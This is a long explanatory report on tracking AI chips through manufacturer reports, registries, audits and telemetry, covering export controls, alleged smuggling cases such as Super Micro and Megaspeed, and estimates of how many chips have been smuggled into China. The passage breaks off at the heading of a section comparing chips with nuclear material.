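# Tracking AI chips: manufacturer reports, audits and telemetry, and what each can show

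## What there is to track, and why governments want to

Tracking AI chips means establishing how many exist, where they are, who holds them and what they compute. An AI chip is a high-performance data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train AI models or run them for customers. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and researchers began using for neural networks in about 2010. The term excludes gaming chips and the general-purpose processors that fill most data centres.

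Governments' interest in tracking AI chips dates mainly from October 2022, when the United States began to require licences for sales of the most advanced ones to China. A licence covers only the shipment, so officials need other ways to find out whether a chip stayed with the declared buyer after it arrived. Even if the chip never moves, a customer on another continent can use it over a network.

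### Why count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for watching computing power, or compute, because the other ingredients of an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) are much harder to track. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a research paper can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to compare, and civil liberties limit how closely a state may watch them. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with finite capacity. Nobody else can use the capacity that one user occupies, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out. Chips also have specifications for operations per second, memory and bandwidth, so officials can add up the capacity of a building full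 of them.

The size of AI supercomputers also makes them easier to track. In 2023, Amazon's cloud division announced one with 20,000 H100s, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A machine like that needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. Few companies can make the parts. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces.

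Sastry and colleagues concede several limits. A satellite photograph of a large data centre does not prove that it contains AI chips, since most such buildings hold general-purpose hardware. Some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, and if developers learn to spread training over many sites, large clusters will become a less reliable guide to who is building what.

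### From designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs its GPUs and holds their specifications and the orders placed with suppliers. The foundry, usually TSMC, prints the design onto silicon wafers, and its production records provide the earliest count of the chips that exist. The customer named in those records is not always the real one. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly procured more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A packager then joins each processor to its memory in one housing, tests it, and records which chips work and which fail. Sastry and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could make advanced chips secretly, because the factories are so hard to build. Inspectors could also look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials.

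Next a server maker builds the chip into a larger machine. One system in Nvidia's Blackwell generation connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. The server maker can match each chip's serial number to a machine and each machine to a buyer. By then Nvidia may already have booked its sale. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that vendors recognise revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips.

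In *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia counts distributors, server makers, system integrators, cloud companies and AI developers alike as "direct customers". Two direct customers brought in 22% and 14% of that year's revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia estimates what happened after the first sale, attributing 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for everywhere else.

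Some servers go straight to a large cloud company. Others pass through a distributor and then one or more resellers, each with invoices for its own purchase and sale. Diversion, the movement of a chip to an unauthorised place or user, usually happens at this stage. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a pattern in which a distributor or shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, and someone relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears, and the paper trail ends there.

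When a chip reaches its data centre, the operator adds it to an inventory, which is the most direct record of what is physically in the building. The chip may still sit idle, since Epoch AI puts the lag between delivery and operation at weeks or months. If the operator is a cloud company, its billing system records who rented the chip and for how long; providers often charge by the chip-hour. The customer knows what the computation was for. The operator may be able to guess from the volume of use and the network traffic, but the chip receives only very low-level instructions, and it is hard to infer the computation's purpose from them.

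### Five questions

Anyone who wants to track chips along this path has five things to find out:

1. How many AI chips exist?
2. Where is each one?
3. Who owns it?
4. Who uses it?
5. What do they use it for?

Answering one of these questions may not answer the next. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor; its location would be the same in both cases. A chip's owner and user also often differ. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, mostly use chips rented from cloud companies. Microsoft in turn rents some capacity from neoclouds (newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) and rents it to its own customers, which puts two firms between the chip's owner and the end user.

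Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had access to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

Ownership can also be complicated. A developer may share a data centre with outside investors through a joint venture, or pledge it as collateral for a loan. Under export law, whether a sale needs a licence can depend on who owns the buyer. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, and the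 shipping address alone will not reveal its parent.

### Stock and flow

The stock is the number of chips that exist, or that someone holds, at a given moment. The flow is the number that move between holders over a period. Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 AI chips. During the year, 40,000 arrive, 5,000 leave for other countries and 10,000 wear out. The flow is 40,000 in and 15,000 out, and the year-end stock is 125,000.

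Now suppose that smugglers also take out 3,000 chips without a record. The ledger still shows 125,000 chips, but the data centres contain 122,000. If the same happens the next year, the ledger will be off by 6,000. Errors in flow records accumulate, and only a fresh count of the stock will expose them. That count would show that 6,000 chips are missing, but not when they left or who took them.

Published estimates of the world's total stock of AI chips are based on sales. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price to get the number of chips sold. A model that brought in $30 billion at an estimated $30,000 per chip would be counted as one million chips, but if the true price was $25,000, Nvidia sold 1.2 million. Epoch AI then adds up the quarters since 2022, reasoning that a chip lasts roughly three to six years and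 that most of the stock is recent.

To compare different makes of chip, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) adds that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. The total leaves out stock that vendors have not yet sold. Epoch AI's breakdown by owner also leaves smuggled chips out of China's share, so the figures are a fair estimate of how many chips exist but weak evidence of where they are.

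### Export controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or users. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On 7 October 2022 it placed controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, which it revised a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, BIS has both loosened and tightened its rules. It issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but announced four months later that it would not enforce it. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review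 for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on remote access and on five countries with a high risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). CSIS judges that BIS lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through their complex supply chains.

### What the tracking is for

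To enforce export controls, officials need to know above all where a chip is and who owns it. They don't need a complete census, because one diverted shipment is enough for a prosecution, and a check that smugglers can sometimes evade may still raise their costs. Who uses the chip has become nearly as important. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute. The H200 rule, for instance, makes exporters list prospective remote users in China and several other countries. In some cases, what the chip computes now matters too. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies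 use to choose what people see.

A government that wants to oversee large training runs at home can usually find the data centres and their owners, but it is harder to learn who is renting the chips and whether they are training a powerful new model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the two thresholds illustrate how a count of chips relates to a training run. Dividing the first by the second gives 10⁶ seconds, so a cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a run large enough to require notification in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of it. The same cluster could instead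 spend that month running finished models to answer users' questions. Running finished models takes up most AI compute, so a regulator can infer from a cluster's capacity what its users could train, but not whether they are training anything.

An international agreement to limit AI development would require the most tracking. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that no covert, dangerous project is under way if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were doing something else. They would need to know how many chips exist, and where almost every one is and what it is being used for. They would also need to identify owners and users wherever someone has to answer for a gap. "Nearly all" is a strict standard. If inspectors accounted for 99% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents,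 the missing 1% would be 150,000, more than seven times the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip supercomputer. The parties would also be rivals, with reason to doubt each other's paperwork.

Some doubt that such an agreement could work. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, argued that nuclear arms control succeeded because inspectors could count physical objects, whereas AI is digital and its advances happen in people's minds. This objection only partly applies to chips, because inspectors can count them too, but a count doesn't show what the chips are computing.

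Governments can seek these answers through reports, audits and telemetry. Reports are records and declarations that manufacturers, sellers, cloud companies and developers provide about their own chips and customers. Audits are independent checks, done in person or, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests, through a video walkthrough that the auditor directs. Telemetry is data that a chip or its server supplies about itself, such as its identity, its power draw, or how long it takes to answer a signal from a trusted server at a known location.

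## Smuggling cases and estimates of missing chips

Most of what the public knows about diverted AI chips comes from criminal cases, news investigations and trade records. Each reveals one scheme or one seller, often long after the chips moved, and none tracks chips routinely, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the United States tightened its export controls, though industry sources told him of large operations by early 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast in October 2023 that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. One prosecution now concerns purchases of about 40,000 chips a year.

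### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker.

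According to the indictment, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Once the servers arrived, the company had them repacked and sent on to China, while false documents named it as the end user. According to the US Justice Department, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often treat the $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. The indictment alleges that "most of the servers" went to China but doesn't give their value, which supports a total between the two figures.

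Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, assuming half were B200s, a model from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. At the same average price, the $510 million would be about 16,000 chips in roughly three weeks.

Prosecutors drew on encrypted messages, business records and surveillance video. Fortune (2026) quotes a text in which the sender offered to ship 512 B200s by February. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a government announcement of other arrests for chip smuggling, and Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and allegedly carried on. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing non-working replicas of servers for an inspection. Such evidence can show what people knew and intended, which a count of chips can't, but investigators usually obtain it only after they have a suspect.

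Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) adds that the indictment covers Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. The plea establishes Sun's guilt, but not the guilt of the others or the number of chips that reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance checks.

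### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to the case as a defendant. Shao runs a Chinese electronics company that, according to the new indictment, has ties to the Chinese military and to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. He allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes a statement in which the US attorney general said that Shao used his companies as a front to hide who the orders were for. Shao is not in US custody.

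The indictment describes Megaspeed as a cloud business that "also facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and The Straits Times quotes its statement that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export rules.

Journalists had raised questions about Megaspeed well before the indictment. Bloomberg, which Epoch AI quotes, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI values the difference of about 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion. It counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most of them seem to be Blackwells.

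A gap between two records is weaker evidence than a message arranging a shipment. This gap came from comparing imports with an on-site count, and some of the 50,000 chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model therefore uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China. The gap still gave investigators a specific quantity to ask about.

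Adding the two cases together would also double-count any of Megaspeed's missing chips that the Super Micro defendants diverted. In April, Epoch AI judged that Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case were different firms with different suppliers, and listed their chips separately. But in the December indictment, prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, among others.

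### Smaller cases and public records

Epoch AI lists a dozen alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that capacity. The others range from a case of about 10,000 chips to one of a college student with six older A100s. The case of a company called Hao Global is the only one where Epoch AI cites a plea deal for the number of chips. It involves 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 1% of the chips on the list.

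Singapore has also prosecuted a case. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes the arrest of three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Epoch AI's entries for the allegations involving Li Ming (about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million) and Aperia (about 10,000, worth $250 million) add up to the same amount.

Researchers can also find chips in records kept for other purposes. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. The government records showed that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. The trade data showed 50 shipments of restricted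 GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also used the company registers to trace Megaspeed's owners, some of whom may have ties to China.

No court has tested these findings, and Kondi says that chips "likely" reach Chinese users by the three routes. Unlike most indictments, though, the purchasing records name the institution that received the chips. The shipments and university purchases total about $15 million, less than 1% of the purchases in the Super Micro case. Kondi counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly and searched only about six months of government records, so the small total is weak evidence of how much smuggling there is.

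News investigations have found far larger amounts by talking to sellers. According to Allen, journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. A year later, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of chips into China in three months. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips. Many of the servers on sale came from Super Micro, however, so some of the same chips may also be in the prosecutors' $2.5 billion, and adding the two figures could count those chips twice.

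### Nvidia's account

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of smuggling, saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). He said that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. But weight isn't much of an obstacle to a smuggler who can hire a freight company. Prosecutors now allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June.

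Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said, and he described "sources of leakages" along the supply chain. Senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

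Nvidia's change of position was limited. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the committee he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. According to Gulf News, he added at the hearing that Nvidia had found no evidence against Megaspeed, but he promised to keep investigating. His testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it went against Nvidia's earlier position and its commercial interest. It does not show how much smuggling happens, and a seller's beliefs about its customers are a poor guide to where the chips are now. Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are also a poor guide, because they were based on where customers were invoiced rather than where the chips were shipped.

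The attorney general has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) describes three export-control bills that gained support after the hearing.

### How researchers estimate the total

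The main estimates use Monte Carlo simulation. Researchers give each uncertain quantity a range, and a computer repeatedly picks a value from every range and works out the total. The median is the middle result, and the central 90% of results show how uncertain the total is, provided the researchers chose sensible ranges.

CNAS published the first widely used estimate in June 2025, based on a simulation of two smuggling routes into China. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which buy larger numbers directly from server makers or chip designers and send a portion to China. The inputs included the number of such cloud companies and the size of their orders, which CNAS took from news reports where it could.

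CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI reports the 90% range as 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

CNAS also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they hope to obtain, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

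Epoch AI built its estimate from both ends. On the diversion side it starts with its list of alleged cases and makes three adjustments:

1. It reduces individual cases where some of the chips may not have reached China. For Super Micro it allows between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth, and for Megaspeed between zero and 50,000 chips.
2. It reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that about 80% of what has been reported is accurate.
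3. It divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have detected, with a median of about 25%.

A rough version of this calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Three-quarters of Super Micro's 141,000 H100-equivalents is about 106,000, and half of Megaspeed's 111,000 is about 55,000. The remaining cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Taking 80% of that leaves about 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives 612,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws from the full ranges, has a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

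To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Drawing on CNAS's work, it assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024. It assumes most sell 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but allows for larger volumes during a few months of 2025 when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. It then scales the result up to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

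Epoch AI averages the two sides to get its main estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The combined range is narrower than either of the original ranges because averaging lets errors in one estimate cancel errors in the other. This holds only to the extent that the errors are independent. Both estimates use some of the same news reports and probably count some of the same chips, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger than the combined range suggests.

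### Which model gives 450,000

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The interview doesn't name the source of the estimate. There are two possible sources, which can be distinguished by their units.

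Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward to reach a total of 452,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives that total in H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity. CNAS's own estimate covers only 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 physical chips for the two years matches both the unit and the period, so its model is almost certainly the source.

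| Median estimate (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

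Epoch AI compiled these figures and calculated ChinaTalk's two-year chip count by combining CNAS's results for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025. The medians for the individual years don't add up exactly to the two-year median, which is normal in simulations of this kind. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of the newer, faster models, so its total is higher by a wider margin in H100-equivalents than in chips.

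The three estimates are related, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk started with CNAS's number, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method and several of its ranges. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the mistake would affect all three.

### What detection leaves out

Known cases are usually treated as a minimum. Tavenner reports that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which together set a floor for the total. Chips in proven cases do count towards a floor, but the rest count only if the allegations are true and the chips arrived, so Epoch AI calls its list "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Epoch AI still thinks the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100-equivalents, because so much smuggling must go unnoticed. That is slightly more confidence than its own model supports, since the model's 90% range starts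 at 290,000.

How far above the known cases the total lies depends mostly on the share detected. Take the 153,000 H100-equivalents left in the calculation above, after the reductions for doubtful cases:

- If those are 50% of all diversion, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.5 = 306,000, and 153,000 have gone undetected.
- If they are 10%, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.53 million, and nearly 1.4 million have gone undetected.

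Both totals rest on the same evidence, but one is five times the other. Smuggling would be a secondary source of compute for China if the total were 306,000, but it would rival or exceed all legal sources if the total were 1.53 million.

Epoch AI had little evidence for choosing 25%. It looked at tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 25% and 33% respectively, and reasoned that chip smuggling leaves a similar financial trail. It expects detection to be better than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. These arguments are sensible but draw on other crimes, so Epoch AI gives a wide range for the share, from 10% to 80% in its main text and from 10% to 60% in a note.

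New cases don't necessarily improve the estimate, because the number of cases alone doesn't show whether smuggling has increased or policing has improved. Suppose prosecutors uncover another scheme involving 20,000 H100-equivalents. If the detected share stays at 25%, the estimate of the total rises by 80,000. But if the case came to light because the government hired more investigators, the detected share has risen, and the total may hardly need to change.

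Detection is also uneven. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US officials secretly placed location trackers in shipments they already considered likely to be diverted. This is a reasonable way to catch smugglers, but it measures smuggling poorly because officials learn most about the routes they already suspect. The public also learns about cases late. The Commerce Department held up shipments to the company in the Super Micro case long before the indictment made the allegations public, and other investigations may still be secret.

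The estimate from the Chinese market avoids some of these problems, because selling restricted chips is not illegal in China and sellers have to advertise to find customers. But journalists can only count the sellers they find, and Epoch AI had to widen its range for 2025 because fewer articles that year reported counts. Epoch AI also assumes that intermediaries handle about 82% of smuggled chips, partly because every known case of diversion involved one. A company that quietly imported chips for its own use would be missing from the market, and probably from the known cases too.

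A better estimate of the share would require checking chips at random, including where nobody suspects smuggling. If inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random and could not account for 50 of them, they could estimate that about 5% of all exported chips were unaccounted for, including those from sellers nobody had thought to investigate. CNAS recommends regular location checks on exported chips, partly because they would provide data on the scale of smuggling.

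## Manufacturer reports and chip registries

A chip registry is a database that links each chip's identifier to its current owner and declared location. Inspectors need such a list to select exported chips for random checks, and CNAS (2024) recommended setting up a registry together with random inspections to deal with diversion. The companies that make, sell and hold the chips would supply the entries, so the registry would be only as reliable as their reports.

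### From the factory to the scrapyard

Registration would start at manufacture. Most manufacturers already number their AI chips, but anyone can copy a number printed on a casing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore calls for an unchangeable identifier burned into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic one. Each chip could, for example, hold a secret key that never leaves it. The chip signs a message with the key, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public key in the registry. Someone who copied only the serial number could not produce the signature.

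When the designer sells a chip, the designer reports the chip's serial number, the buyer and the date. The first buyer is often a server maker, so this report rarely identifies the company that will run the chip. Identifying that company requires a further report each time the chip changes hands.

Suppose a designer registers 1,000 chips and sells them all to a server maker. The server maker sells 800 to a cloud company and 200 to a distributor, which resells them to a university. Each seller reports the serial numbers of the chips it sold, and each buyer confirms the ones it received. If only sellers reported, a dishonest distributor could keep its 200 chips and name the university as their new owner. With both reports, the chips stay registered to the distributor until the university confirms receiving them. If the university confirms only 190, the distributor has to explain what happened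 to the other ten.

Chips also burn out, and owners scrap them. The owner would report the serial numbers so that the registry could close those entries. A signed statement may be enough for a handful of chips. Shavit proposes an investigation when one owner reports many chips lost or destroyed, because the owner may be lying to evade oversight.

The last step is reconciliation. At regular intervals, the registry's operator uses the reports to calculate how many chips each owner should have and compares the result with a count.

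### Three designs

Shavit wants to verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each developer's chips, so they need to know which chips the developer owns and that it has no secret stockpile. The count would begin in the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, and Shavit suggests monitoring them, for example with continuous video of key machines. Governments could detect new plants by tracking sales of lithography equipment. There are more packaging plants, so wafers would need secure transport to them. If any wafers disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. The chain of custody would end when the registry, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory, records the final owner. Individuals who buy a few chips could be exempt as long as their share stays small.

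*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes a registry for the United States alone. Chip vendors would register what they make, and BIS would receive a report of each transfer. Registration looked easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them. A registry that began at the first sale would miss those chips, which is a good reason to begin at manufacture.

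Transfers would be harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that did not comply. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly.

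Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt AI training above a set scale. They propose two linked sets of records. In a global supply registry, chipmakers, factories and suppliers would declare their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. A chain-of-custody database would then record each finished chip's past and present owners, location and declared use. Customs officers could seize undeclared chips, and suppliers could refuse firmware updates to owners who broke the rules.

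| | Shavit | Convergence Analysis | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Factories, then each holder up to the final owner and any later one | Two or three US vendors, then companies that transfer chips | Chipmakers, factories and suppliers, then every holder |
| What | Chip identifier and owner | Chips made and transfers | Production and sales; each chip's owner, location and declared use |
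| When | At manufacture, on resale and on damage | At manufacture and on transfer | At manufacture and on transfer |
| To whom | An international consortium of governments | BIS | A new international technical body |

In all three designs, a change of owner triggers a report. This is an advantage over a quarterly return, which might arrive long after the chips have gone. In the Super Micro case, thousands of chips allegedly left for China within about three weeks.

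Vendor registration, the first half of the Convergence Analysis design, would be the easiest part to introduce because the United States already has authority over the vendors. But smugglers usually operate further down the chain, among distributors and resellers. Shavit's directory and the chain-of-custody database would reach them if governments could agree on an international body to run either one.

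### The accounting identity

Reconciliation rests on a simple identity:

**opening stock + additions − removals = expected closing stock**

The unexplained gap is the expected closing stock minus the number of chips that someone actually counts. Take a cloud company over one year:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50,000 |
| Bought new | + 12,000 |
| Bought second-hand | + 3,000 |
| Sold | − 4,000 |
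| Scrapped | − 1,000 |
| **Expected closing stock** | **60,000** |
| Counted | 59,400 |
| **Unexplained gap** | **600** |

The 50,000-chip gap at Megaspeed came from a similar subtraction, with imports on one side and Nvidia's on-site count on the other.

Checking serial numbers reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose that 150 of the 59,400 chips in the building are not on the company's account. Then only 59,250 of its 60,000 registered chips are present, and 750 are missing. The company shows that 500 of these are at a repair depot, which leaves 250 unexplained. The 150 extra chips may be a purchase that the company forgot to confirm, or chips it was hiding for someone else. Comparing totals would have shown only a gap of 600, without separating the missing chips from the extra ones.

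The identity also holds for the whole world. Every sale removes chips from one account and adds them to another, so the sales cancel out when the operator adds up all the accounts. The total equals the opening stock plus the chips manufactured minus the chips destroyed. If the sales do not cancel out, a buyer or seller has reported a transfer that the other did not, and the operator can identify the two companies from the serial numbers.

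Some false reports leave no gap between expected and actual stock. If the cloud company ships 600 chips to a smuggler and records them as scrapped, its expected stock falls to 59,400, which matches the number it still has. A chip that the factory never registered is also missing from the calculation. Shavit would therefore monitor production lines and investigate large losses, because at those two points a chip can enter or leave the accounts without a buyer to confirm it.

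A new registry would also have to account for chips sold before it opened. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might never locate. The stock is now far larger. If a registry started from an estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents and that estimate was 5% too low, it would miss 750,000 H100-equivalents from the start. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The error would shrink as old chips wore out or fell behind newer ones. If chips have a working life of three to six years, a registry that opened in 2027 would cover most of the useful stock by the early 2030s.

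### The comparison with nuclear material

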